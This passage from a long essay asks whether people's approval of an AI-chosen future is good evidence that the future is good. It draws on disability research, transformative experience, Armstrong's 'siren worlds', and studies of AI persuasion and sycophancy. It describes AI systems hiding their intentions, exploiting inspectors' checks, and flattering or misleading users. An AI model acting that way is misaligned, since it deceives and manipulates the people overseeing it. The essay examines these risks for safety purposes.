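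Outsiders seem to expect disabled people's lives to go much worse than those people report. Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 people with disabilities for *The disability paradox*, and 54.3% of those with moderate to serious disabilities said their quality of life was good or excellent. In *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'*, which Gill (1999) helped a disability-rights group compile, 86% of people with high-level quadriplegia rated their quality of life as average or better, while only 17% of emergency staff thought they would do so if they had such an injury.

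According to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, research suggests that the gap can't be explained mainly by disabled people using the rating scale differently and meaning something worse by "good" than other people do. Healthy people who imagine a disability concentrate on the parts of life it would change, and they underestimate how well people adapt. A judge who imagines life among the humanoids may similarly concentrate on the missing hammers, which the inhabitants presumably don't.

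But the evidence doesn't show that disability makes no difference. Barnes quoted two legal scholars who wrote that people who acquire disabilities typically lose little enjoyment of life, or none permanently. Hiller reviewed the studies in *How Does Disability Affect Wellbeing?* (2023) and disagreed. In a famous 1978 study, the 29 participants with spinal cord injuries rated their earlier happiness at 4.41 out of 5 and their happiness about a year after the accident at 2.96, although the study is supposed to have shown that people injured in accidents soon become as happy as before.

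Hiller found the same pattern in larger studies. Using a German survey that had followed people for years, Richard Lucas found that those who became disabled were still half a standard deviation less satisfied than before, even after he controlled for income and employment. In another analysis, people who had been seriously disabled for at least four years had an average satisfaction of 4.16 on a scale from 1 to 7. That is above the midpoint, which fits Hiller's conclusion that disabled people in wealthy countries typically live good lives but have lower well-being on average than others.

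Scholars still dispute how much of the difference comes from disability itself. In a British study, social factors accounted for 73% of the difference. Hiller thinks pain and lost sleep explain part of the rest, while Barnes doubts that such varied studies agree as well as he believes. In a later summary, *How Disability Affects Well-Being* (2025), Hiller says his findings give some support to both sides.

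The main lesson for a judge is that a person's life can be good and still be worse than the life they could have had. Hiller also notes that in some studies, adults born with cerebral palsy or spina bifida were as satisfied as everyone else. People born into a strange future are in a similar position, because they have built their goals around the only life they know. Their satisfaction may mean that nothing is missing, or that they never came to want what is missing. The first generation can say more about what changed, but they also lived through the upheaval.

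### A judge who would have to become someone else

The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks an outsider can't assess some lives by imagining them. In *Vampires and life decisions* (Oxford University Press, 2014), she supposes that you have a single chance to become a vampire. All your friends, whose interests and lives were much like yours, have done it and love it. They say that life now has a purpose it never had, but that they can't really explain it to a human.

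Paul calls such an experience *transformative* because it teaches you something you couldn't learn any other way and changes your core preferences. A judge who moved to the hidden-textbook world for twenty years would learn what life there is like. But by then they might share the inhabitants' values, in which case their verdict would be no better evidence than any other inhabitant's.

Other philosophers think that outsiders can know more than Paul allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports several replies, mostly about becoming a parent. Elizabeth Harman argues that people can learn something about parenthood by helping to raise a much younger sibling. Amy Kind argues that someone with a good imagination can work up from babysitting to imagining parenthood. Nomy Arpaly blames our poor imaginations for what we fail to foresee. For example, most people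 have never considered that coffee would be cold by the time it reached a giraffe's stomach, but they could have worked this out.

A judge can look for partial experiences of this kind. Puzzle enthusiasts who refuse to look up answers know something about life without textbooks, and residents of a nursing home that won't let them use the stove know something about life with the humanoids. Their reports are useful because these people still share most of the judge's other values.

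Statistics about other people might help too. In *Arguing with the Vampire*, Bloom (2019) says he disagrees with Paul mainly about how much such data should count. Sarah Moss points out that even if half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, a pregnant woman can't give herself a 50% chance of finding it so unless she knows that she isn't in a group with a different rate. If the rate is only 10% among mothers who decline an epidural, and she might decline one, she doesn't know which figure applies to her.

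This matters less for a Last Judge, who is deciding for everyone and so wants the average. But if the future has changed its people a great deal, the judge can't learn from their average how people with today's values would fare there.

Paul suggests that we make such choices by asking whether we want to discover who we will become. That may be good advice for someone deciding whether to become a vampire, but a Last Judge who followed it would satisfy their own curiosity by imposing the change on people who would rather not find out.

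### Two selves with opposite verdicts

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives this problem a mathematical form. Standard models of an AI's decisions use one fixed *reward function*, a rule that scores each outcome. In the paper's model, a person's state of mind θ determines which reward function applies, and the AI's actions can change θ. The person can therefore score the same event differently after they change.

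Suppose an AI plans for two periods and must either leave a woman her tools or bring in the humanoids. At first she values liberty, and she scores a period with her tools at 2 and a period with the humanoids at −3. One period with the humanoids would change her, and she would then score tools at −1 and humanoids at 8.

| Whose scores count | Tools in both periods | Humanoids in both periods |
|---|---|---|
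| The earlier self, for both periods | 4 | −6 |
| The later self, for both periods | −2 | 16 |
| In each period, the self she is at the time | 4 | 5 |
| Whoever she has become by the end | 4 | 16 |

The woman's earlier self prefers the tools by 10 points, and her later self prefers the humanoids by 18. In the third row, the humanoids get −3 from the earlier self and 8 from the later one, for a total of 5. If she keeps the tools, she never changes, so they get 2 both times, for a total of 4. An AI that maximizes the score in either of the last two rows brings in the humanoids. The woman then sincerely tells the judge that she loves them.

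Carroll and colleagues study a class of simple cases in which an AI can permanently switch a person from one state of mind to another. They prove that an AI that maximizes satisfaction as people feel it will always make the switch if it plans far enough ahead and the changed person could be more satisfied on average than the unchanged person ever could be. Such an AI would produce approving inhabitants whether or not their earlier selves were right to object.

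But the judge can't just side with the earlier self. In one of the paper's examples, an AI can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If Bob is already one when the AI learns what he wants, an AI that follows his initial wishes will keep him that way, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. If the AI helps him become one, he will hate it, but an AI that follows his original ambition will keep him writing.

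A stricter rule would accept a plan only if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as having no AI. The humanoids fail because the earlier self rates them −6 and the tools 4. But in some of the examples, the only plan that passes is to do nothing. If Yudkowsky is right that every good future would horrify us, the rule would also let people today veto all of them. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose scores count, and find that each either permits influence people wouldn't want or is too cautious to be practical.

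We also can't tell from the scores which self to believe. If we replace the humanoids in the table with a course of physiotherapy that the woman dreads and later values, the scores stay the same, but most of us will side with her later self. The judge therefore has to look at how she came to change her mind.

### How the approval came about

Nora Ammann's *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. In her view, legitimacy depends on how a change happens, so a good result isn't enough. She compares two people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something, so he listens for weeks and keeps going to concerts until he appreciates it. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Daniel could have stopped at any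 point, but the cult undermined Elsa's ability to stop.

Ammann's distinction also helps show what approval proves. Daniel could have listened for weeks and stayed bored, so his love of jazz is some evidence that jazz is worth loving. The cult could probably have made Elsa love the sound of a dishwasher, so her enthusiasm is almost no evidence about jazz, though jazz may still be as good as she thinks.

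Based on this, a judge can check four things about a change in values that led people to approve of their world:

- **Awareness.** They knew that their values were changing and what was changing them.
- **Reasons they could contest.** They heard arguments and had experiences that they could question, and they could hear from critics.
- **A real exit.** They could stop or turn back at a price that an ordinary person could pay.
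- **No influence aimed at approval.** Nobody chose what they saw and heard in order to make them approve.

Many changes meet only some of these conditions. Ammann's third jazz lover, Finley, became obsessed with jazz after a recommendation system kept suggesting videos about it. Finley could have stopped watching, but the system served a company's commercial interests and may have exploited compulsive habits. Finley's approval is probably better evidence than Elsa's and worse than Daniel's.

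A reader of Ammann's work objected that some changes are fine even though nobody can stop halfway, just as it can be fine to cross a hanging bridge that is dangerous to stop on. The judge can allow for this by asking whether people understood the change before it began, and what those who have been through it now say about it.

Children are a harder case, because nobody chooses their first values. If approval counted only from people who had known of alternatives and been able to leave since birth, no one's approval of their own society would count, including the judge's. A fairer test is whether people who grew up in a society can later compare it with others, criticize it and leave. Mond's citizens fail this test because they can't compare their society with others and are exiled if they criticize it.

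### Approval in conversations with AI

Some evidence already shows how people rate AI that may be distorting their judgment. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

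They looked for conversations that might give the user false beliefs, lead them to act against their own values, or replace their value judgments with the AI's. In typical cases of the last kind, users asked who was right in a quarrel with a partner, and the AI called the partner toxic or told the users to leave. The users rarely objected.

Severe cases were rare. A severe risk of false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and severe forms of the other two risks each appeared in between 0.01% and 0.1%. Moderate or severe risks were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%).

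Sharma and colleagues then examined over 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to interactions with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds, and to those in which they had actually come to believe something false. Most users in the main sample who had come to believe something false showed no regret, and some had ended relationships because of what they now believed.

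Ratings were well below average when users had actually acted against their values or adopted value judgments that weren't their own. This offers limited reassurance because the researchers often identified these cases by expressions of regret, which made low ratings likely. In the main sample, they found no case in which an AI had actually distorted someone's value judgments, but they could have found one only if the user had shown in the same conversation that something was wrong. They would have missed someone whose values had changed completely and who was pleased about it.

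A thumbs up after a chat is a much weaker endorsement than approval of a whole way of life. The raters were also self-selected, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer. Still, the study makes it harder to assume that people will notice when an AI misleads them and mark it down.

### What to ask the inhabitants

At the end of "With Folded Hands", Underhill tells a humanoid that he is perfectly happy and that it won't have to operate on him. He is lying out of fear. Sledge no longer objects either, but that is because surgery has removed his objection. Both men would count as satisfied in a survey, so the judge needs questions that reveal the difference.

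| What the judge wants to know | In the hidden-textbook world | In the humanoids' world |
|---|---|---|
| Is it safe to say no? | What happened to the last person who published? | What happened to the last person who complained? |
| Do they know the alternative? | Have you ever used an open library? | Have you ever mended anything yourself? |
| Does their approval survive a real choice? | After a year with textbooks, did you want to go back? | After a month without humanoids, did you call them back? |
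| Are they making a bargain? | Would you lose your friends if you left your group? | Would you lose your home and medical care? |
| Who is missing from the survey? | Where are the people who hated the secrecy? | Who has had an operation, and what did they say before it? |

The judge should question Underhill where no humanoid can hear him. If he and his neighbors could send the humanoids away for a month, and most of the people then wanted the humanoids back, the judge would learn something from their approval. The humanoids would presumably forbid the trial as too dangerous, so the judge would never get that evidence.

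People in the hidden-textbook world may have no reason to lie, but their initiation rituals make their approval less reliable as evidence. In 1959, the psychologists Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills had some college women go through an embarrassing initiation before joining a discussion group. These women then rated a deliberately dull discussion more highly than did women who had a mild initiation or none. Members of a secret physics society may love its secrets partly because of what they went through to learn them. The judge should also ask people who discovered the same laws without a ritual, and people who tried for years and discovered nothing.

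A Last Judge would hear all these answers only through the AI's forecast, and the AI might have chosen a world whose people give good ones.

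## Futures that look good because they were selected to look good

If an AI picks a future based on the answers its inhabitants will give, a judge's approval of that future is hard to interpret. Suppose the AI considers a billion futures and shows the judge the one they are most likely to approve. The judge may approve because that future is very good, or because it happens to exploit weaknesses in how they assess futures. In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong warns that the judge should worry more about the second explanation as the search widens.

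### The siren world

Armstrong starts with an evil AI that has hidden its intentions. Its builders let it do nothing except design future worlds, each with a plan for bringing it about. People inspect a design, and if they approve, the plan goes ahead exactly as described. The AI has to carry out these steps honestly, so it can do harm only through its choice of worlds to show.

The inspectors rely on what Armstrong calls *inspection criteria*, which include their values, the questions they ask, the measures they use to summarize what they see, the ways they follow up a first impression, and any clever schemes for finding out what is going on. For a judge, questioning Underhill where no humanoid can hear him would be one such criterion. However thorough the criteria are, they are far simpler than a whole universe. A superintelligent AI can therefore design a world that passes every check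 and fill the rest of it with suffering. A world like this, which looks irresistible but hides great evil, is called a *siren world*.

The future in Armstrong's example at first looks "complicated, wrong and scary", with a hint of something more. The inspector digs deeper, notices patterns, and begins to feel that they understand goodness better than before. They find confirmation of their half-formed ideas about a worthwhile life. Whenever they have a doubt, they soon discover another reason to admire the world. Armstrong can imagine falling for this himself, and he invites readers who think they are immune to picture someone else being fooled.

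Growing to like an alien future doesn't prove that it is good, because a siren world, a bad future designed to seem good, would have the same effect. Fading horror is reassuring if a judge gets over their horror at 70% of good futures but only 15% of bad ones. But if an AI has designed the bad futures to win the judge over, and succeeds with 90% of them, fading horror raises a 30% chance of a bad future to about 36%.

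Yudkowsky came to like the hidden textbooks in much the same way, but nobody had searched a billion worlds for the one most likely to charm him, so his change of heart may still be some evidence that such a world would be good. If an AI had picked the same world because it predicted he would come to like it, his change of heart would mainly be evidence that the AI could predict his reactions.

### Why the search needs no villain

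If an evil AI could design a siren world, then siren worlds are among the possible futures. A search through all possible futures will find them even if the people running it mean well.

Armstrong accepts that eutopias may outnumber siren worlds, because a siren world needs both misery and a vast apparatus for hiding it, while a happy world needs only happy people. But he thinks the highest-scoring futures will mostly be *marketing worlds*, which are optimized to seem good whatever they are like. A marketing world may be bad as a side effect of optimizing only for appearances, but nobody has deliberately hidden anything terrible in it.

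He illustrates this with a contest between two superintelligences. One looks after independent, happy people without compelling them to do anything. The other controls puppets that an observer can't tell from real people. If both know how the observer will score their worlds, the second will probably win, because it can make its puppets do whatever scores highest, while the first leaves its people to live as they choose. People in a eutopia don't keep saying they are happy for an observer's benefit. But Underhill tells a humanoid that he is perfectly happy, so a search that rewarded such statements would rank his town above a free one where people complain.

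Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the programmers filter futures by a summary score, have another AI examine those that pass, and let a human look at the winner. The search will then favor futures that get past all three. One commenter proposed making the AI hand over its full design in a form that anyone could examine, which might expose the puppets. That would make deception harder, but the search would still favor futures whose designs pass the examination.

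Another commenter objected that nobody can search through whole universes. Armstrong replied that we might still ask an AI to simulate the consequences of its choice, and then we could glance at them and approve or refuse, as a Last Judge does. Limiting the judge to three tries doesn't limit how many futures the AI searches, because it could discard a billion before the first try.

Paul Christiano, whose work had inspired the idea of siren worlds, asked why the search should be more powerful than the evaluation. Armstrong answered that a powerful search requires only a powerful AI, while an excellent evaluation would mean we had essentially solved the problem of specifying human values.

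### How much of a high score is real

A simple model shows how selection inflates a score. Suppose a judge gives each future a score *S* = *V* + *E*, where *V* is the future's true value and *E* is the judge's error. *V* and *E* are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2. The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-looking of 1,000 futures scores on average about 3.24 × √2 ≈ 4.6.

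A future that scores 4.6 has an expected value of only about 2.3, because value and error have the same spread and so contribute equally, on average, to a high score.

| Futures searched | Score of the best-looking one | Its expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

The fraction depends on how accurate the judge is. In general, the expected value is the score multiplied by σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_E²), where σ_V and σ_E are the standard deviations of value and error. If the judge's errors have twice the spread of the true values, the expected value is only a fifth of the score.

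In this model, widening the search is still worthwhile because the true value of the chosen future keeps rising, even though it falls short of how good that future looks. The best-looking of 1,000 futures has only about a one in a thousand chance of being worse than average. A commenter on Armstrong's post argued against him that, although the future that looks best is probably not the best one, that alone gives no reason to think it worse than one picked at random from those that look acceptable.

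The commenter would be right if the judge's errors were normally distributed, since very large errors would then almost never happen. But the errors may be *heavy-tailed*, meaning that huge ones are uncommon but not negligible. Suppose that one future in 10,000 triggers a quirk in the judge that adds 10 points to its score. A search of 1,000 futures has about a 10% chance of including one. A search of 100,000 will include about ten, and one of them will almost certainly win. The winner's expected value is then about 1.1, compared with about 3.1 if no future triggered the quirk. If still rarer futures trigger worse quirks that add even more points, the winner's expected value falls back toward the average as the search widens, even as its score keeps rising.

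Another commenter argued that we should expect something like this because a world gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, while exploiting a human bias stays about as hard. An AI optimizing for human approval will therefore eventually find it easier to exploit the bias than to improve the world. The commenter added that the future selected this way could still be very good, though not nearly as good as the best available.

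Some readers thought marketing worlds were implausible because good things tend to come together. Someone who asks for a fast, efficient car will get an aerodynamic one without mentioning aerodynamics, and a society with excellent education and little poverty probably has less crime too. Armstrong replied that some worlds may have plenty of both what we ask for and what we forget to mention, but the world with the most of what we ask for needn't be one of them. The readers have a point about ordinary societies, where people can't easily fake one good thing without having the others. Their objection is weaker if the AI controls how people look and behave, because it can then make them appear free when they aren't. The more control the AI has over the people in a future, the less a judge should trust how that future looks.

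### When comfort is a warning sign

If an AI has selected futures to please the judge, a future that feels comfortable can be more likely to be bad than one that feels horrifying. Suppose Yudkowsky is nearly right about good futures, and only a tenth of them feel comfortable, while half of the bad futures do because the AI chose them for that. A bad future is then five times as likely as a good one to feel comfortable, so comfort raises a 30% chance that the future is bad to about 68%. Discomfort lowers it to about 19%.

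If only 5% of bad futures felt comfortable, comfort would instead lower the chance that the future is bad to 18%. The judge feels the same comfort in both cases, so to interpret it they have to know how the AI chose what to show them.

A judge who doubts Yudkowsky's claim has less reason to worry about a future that feels comfortable. If 60% of good futures and 50% of bad ones feel comfortable, learning that a future feels comfortable slightly lowers the chance that it is bad, from 30% to 26%.

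A fixed rule such as "refuse anything comfortable" would also be a mistake. An AI that knew the rule could add a few harmless shocks to a bad future, and Armstrong's siren world already starts with some. If the shocks made bad futures feel comfortable only a tenth of the time, the same as good ones, comfort would not help the judge tell them apart.

### How AI already wins approval

Experiments on persuasion show this kind of selection on a small scale. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had British adults talk with AI models that tried to change their minds about a political issue. The three experiments involved 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a percentage scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their ratings with those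 of people who had no persuasive conversation.

In some conditions, the researchers used a second AI model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how a reply would change someone's opinion. The chatbot wrote 12 or 20 possible replies at each turn and sent the one that the second model predicted would be most persuasive. For open-source models, this increased the average change in opinion by 2.3 percentage points. One small model moved opinions by about 9 points instead of about 6, which made it at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. Across the small model and a larger open-source one, the share of claims that were accurate fell by 2.2 points.

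The gain for commercial models was only about 0.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies were more alike, which left less variation to select from. A superintelligent AI choosing among whole futures would have far more varied options.

They also estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training they had tested would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. Of its claims, 29.7% would be inaccurate, compared with 16.0%. The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. If so, the inaccuracy is a side effect of optimizing for something else, like the badness of a marketing world.

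*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) found that AI can also persuade better than human experts, even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance, practiced for hours and competed for £1,000 bonuses. The AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. Its advantage seems to come from producing a lot of information quickly, because coached experts could tie with an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

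This is awkward for a judge who wants to question the AI at length. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message. The judge could ask for short written answers, delivered slowly enough for someone to check each claim. The judge would get fewer answers, but the AI would lose much of the advantage it has in conversation.

Flattery is another way to win approval. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

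In one of three experiments, 800 Americans discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who had a flattering chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right than those who had a more critical one, and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. According to the 2025 preprint, they rated its replies 9% higher in quality.

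In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that the same reply came from an AI. Flattery affected both groups about equally, so telling people the advice came from an AI didn't protect them. It had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. This is worrying because a judge who trusts an AI for seeming impartial may be more easily swayed by its flattery.

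If developers train their models on users' ratings, they will select for flattery without meaning to, including flattery that could damage a user's marriage.

These studies concern political opinions and personal quarrels, and a judge would presumably examine a whole future more carefully than a participant examines a chat. The Reddit verdicts are only majority opinions, so the models may sometimes have been right to disagree. But the 2025 persuasion study and the flattery study used models that are now old, and a superintelligent AI would be much more persuasive than any of them.

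### Searching less

Armstrong's main remedy is to stop looking for the best-looking future. He thinks most futures that a judge would call "really great" are not siren or marketing worlds, so picking one of them at random would probably turn out well. He came to prefer a simpler version, suggested by a reader called Lumifer, in which the judge looks at futures one at a time and takes the first acceptable one.

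He also suggests searching fewer futures. This reduces the chance of finding a siren world, but also of finding a good one. A thousand random worlds would probably contain neither, and he guesses that we would need to search at least a trillion to find good ones. In the comments he supposes that one world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is a siren or marketing world. A random search of 10¹⁰² worlds would then find about a hundred acceptable ones, with a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of including a siren or marketing world.

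The best search size depends on how bad and how common siren worlds are. Suppose ordinary futures follow the normal model above, but one future in 10,000 is a siren world that always gets the highest score and has a true value of −100.

| Futures searched | Chance of including a siren world | Expected true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.0 |
| 30 | 0.3% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.8 |
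| 1,000 | 10% | −7.4 |

Another option is to search only futures that follow from a few important decisions. With 25 yes-or-no choices, such as whether to switch on each of 25 AIs, there are 2²⁵ futures, or about 33 million. Armstrong thinks so few futures are unlikely to include a marketing world, provided none of the AIs is optimizing for the judge's approval. And because people pick decisions that matter, these futures are much more likely to include an acceptable one than 33 million random worlds are.

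A commenter showed how easily that condition could fail. Suppose one decision is whether to buy shares in a small AI startup, and the investment eventually leads to an AI whose goal is to turn everything into paperclips. That AI has a reason to make its future appealing to anyone who inspects it beforehand. It might cover the Earth in billboards that argue persuasively for building it and explain how. The inspector reads one in the forecast and builds the AI, whether or not they buy the shares. Even a very short list of futures is dangerous if one of them contains such an AI.

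Another commenter doubted that deceptively attractive worlds are rare. People who try to build a benevolent AI are more likely to get it slightly wrong than exactly right, and the result may look much like a siren or marketing world. A misjudged utopia is one such world. If these worlds are common, a judge who takes the first acceptable future still errs at their usual rate. Suppose 30% of futures are bad, and the judge accepts half of the bad ones and 90% of the good ones. The first future they accept then has about a 19% chance of being bad. That risk is much lower than if they chose the most seductive future, but it is still substantial.

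Settling for the first acceptable future also fails if a malicious AI decides the order in which the judge sees them, since it will show its siren world first. The judge needs candidates that the AI didn't choose by predicting the judge's approval. If the AI chose a plan on other grounds and never tried to predict the verdict, the judge's inspection is an independent check.

Years later, a reader asked Armstrong whether it would be better to keep optimizing but carefully model what we don't know about our own preferences. He largely agreed, but thought some pressure against optimizing might still be useful.

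### Questions the AI has not seen

One commenter proposed measuring the problem by giving the AI only half of what we care about and checking how often its futures happen to satisfy the other half. Teachers do something similar when they set exam questions that weren't in the practice papers.

Suppose a judge writes forty questions and gives the AI twenty. A future that is good all round should do about as well on the questions the AI hasn't seen. If it passes all twenty known questions but only six of the others, the AI has probably found a future that fits the known questions rather than a good future. In the humanoids example, the known questions might cover accidents, illness and reported contentment, and a withheld one might be how many people mended something themselves last year. In the hidden textbooks example, the AI might know that the judge wants people to love science, but not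 that the judge will ask whether the parents of a sick child can find out what is wrong.

The test works best on a marketing world that an AI found by optimizing only for the known questions. It is much weaker if the AI can also predict the judge's other questions, as a superintelligent AI probably could. A judge could borrow questions from people the AI knows little about, if there are any.

A withheld question also loses its value once the AI learns that a future failed because of it, since the AI can then make sure its next proposal passes. Yudkowsky's limit of one bit helps here because a judge who answers only 0 doesn't reveal which question led to the refusal.

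## How idealized reflection would decide the case

A judge who withholds half of their questions can catch an AI that has tailored a future to the other half. But all forty questions come from the judge's present values, which may be mistaken. Idealized reflection addresses this by relying on what the judge would think of the same future if they knew more, thought longer and were closer to the person they wish to be.

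The judge's discomfort is parochial if it would disappear with better information and thinking, but if it would survive or grow, the AI has made a mistake. The same test applies to comfort, because a future that feels comfortable now might horrify the judge once they understood it.

The reason the discomfort would disappear matters, because a drug, a siren world or twenty years of habit could also remove it. Anyone who uses the rule therefore has to say which changes improve a person's thinking and which only change their mind. Philosophers have proposed several sets of conditions for making this distinction.

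### Who does the reflecting

In "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952), the American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that calling an act right means that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. Campbell (2018), in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*, lists the conditions that Firth's observer must meet:

- **Omniscient:** they know all the facts that aren't themselves ethical.
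- **Omnipercipient:** they can imagine all those facts vividly.
- **Disinterested:** they don't favor any particular person's interests, including their own.
- **Dispassionate:** they have no emotions, such as jealousy, that are directed at particular people.
- **Consistent:** they react in the same way to the same case every time.
- **Otherwise human.**

Firth left love and compassion out of his ideal observer because he thought they help a judge only through the knowledge and disinterestedness that go with them. Campbell disagrees, makes the observer benevolent, and treats welfare as the only thing that matters morally in itself. This could change the verdict on the humanoids, because Campbell's observer would approve of confiscating every hammer if people's lives went better for them as a result, however much liberty they lost.

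Firth remarked that any plausible description of the ideal observer would be "a partial description of God". Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, objects that it is unclear how we could know such a being's reactions or why they should move us. He prefers the impartial spectator that Adam Smith described in 1759, whom people imagine by drawing on how they judge others and how others judge them. In Ben-Moshe's version, a society first forms a spectator who corrects for misinformation and self-interest but may keep the society's biases. In a slaveholding society, this spectator might weigh all slaveholders' interests fairly but ignore those of the people they enslave. Only later does the society form a universal spectator, who considers everyone affected. A fair-minded Last Judge from 1800 could easily have stopped at the first stage.

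*On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (Kawall 2006) answers the worry that we can't know how an ideal observer would react. A theory like Firth's explains what makes an act right, and doesn't tell anyone to decide by pretending to be omniscient. We only need to predict the observer's reaction, just as we can predict what a bat will do without having echolocation. A Last Judge could likewise predict where ideal reflection would lead without carrying it out. But we can check our predictions about bats by watching them, which we can't do with an ideal observer. Kawall's reply is most convincing for familiar cases such as torture, where we have good reason to expect disapproval, but the judge's hardest cases are unfamiliar.

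Richard Brandt replaced the outside observer with the person whose desire is in question. His book *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) describes a procedure he called *cognitive psychotherapy*, which is narrower than the treatment of that name. According to Sennett's *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, the person confronts the relevant information repeatedly, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Brandt excludes all other influences, including other people's prestige, value-laden language, rewards, punishments and artificially induced moods. He counts a desire or aversion as rational if it would survive this procedure, and irrational otherwise.

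Yudkowsky's objections to the hidden textbooks faded as he pictured that world vividly and at length. But he made up the details he was adding, so he wasn't confronting information in Brandt's sense. His change of heart is therefore not yet an example of discomfort that disappears under better information.

Brandt accepted that his definition counts an aversion as rational if someone learned it so firmly in childhood that no facts could change it. That could include an American's disgust at interracial marriage in 1958. Sennett suggests adding a third category. An aversion would be irrational if facts would weaken or remove it, rational if facts would create or strengthen it, and non-rational if facts would have no effect. The basic rule needs a similar refinement, because discomfort that grows as the judge learns more is better evidence of a mistake than discomfort that no facts would change.

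In "Moral Realism" (1986), Peter Railton uses a better-informed self as an adviser. He starts with an actual person, A, and imagines A+, who has full knowledge of A's body, mind, circumstances and history, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and no defects in reasoning about means to ends. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual situation, rather than what A+ wants for himself.

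Railton's example is Lonnie, a homesick traveler with an upset stomach who craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. He would want Lonnie to drink clear liquids, even knowing how distasteful Lonnie finds them. If Lonnie suspected that milk was a bad idea, learning what Lonnie-Plus thinks would strengthen the suspicion. Learning that Lonnie-Plus approved of the milk would have weakened the suspicion.

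Railton points out that A+ presumably wants no more information for himself, because he already has all of it. A fully informed judge of the hidden-textbook world would have nothing left to discover, and so might see no point in protecting discovery. The judge therefore has to act as an adviser to people who still have something to find out.

Railton offers this as an account of what is good for a person, and he accepts that some people's interests might include things that others find wrong or repulsive. Zhuang argues against this account in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, and *On the limits of idealized values* doubts that an imagined self can supply an authoritative standard at all.

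John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) describes a kind of reflection that needs no superhuman knowledge. People start with their *considered judgments*, the moral judgments they make confidently, when they are not upset or frightened and don't stand to gain from the answer. They then look for principles that fit these judgments. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, they revise whichever seems less secure, and they continue until their principles and judgments agree, a state Rawls called *reflective equilibrium*. A judge takes one step toward it by giving up the principle "never make people safe against their will" because it would forbid seat-belt laws.

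Rawls's conditions exclude a judgment made in the first moment of horror, because the judge is upset. The judge has to calm down and see whether they still hold it. If they do, the judgment may be secure enough to overturn a principle that seemed to justify the future.

### What each clause of CEV adds

Yudkowsky's CEV applies this kind of reflection to the whole of humanity and has an AI predict the result. He describes it in a series of clauses, each correcting a different kind of error.

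The AI first corrects for factual mistakes by working out what people would want if they "knew more". Fred, who asked for box A, would ask for box B if he knew that the diamond was there.

"Thought faster" covers people who have the facts but haven't used them well. Yudkowsky imagines someone planning to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. With another week to think, they would see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. Arbital also emphasizes moral arguments. A person who wants revenge on a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations.

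The next clause, "were more the people we wished we were", deals with desires that people would rather not have. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts others. An AI that can read Fred's mind finds that he hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalization. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. If he hated less, his plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. Fred's own ideals rule out the killing, even if learning more about Steve would not have changed his mind.

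Finally, the AI estimates what people would want if they "had grown up farther together". Yudkowsky wants it to model people living and arguing with others, since that is how real people change, rather than a person who makes every decision alone in a padded cell. CEV therefore allows the social influence that Brandt mostly tried to shut out, but people's extrapolated wishes can exclude kinds of influence they don't want to count, such as the most appealing trash-talk television.

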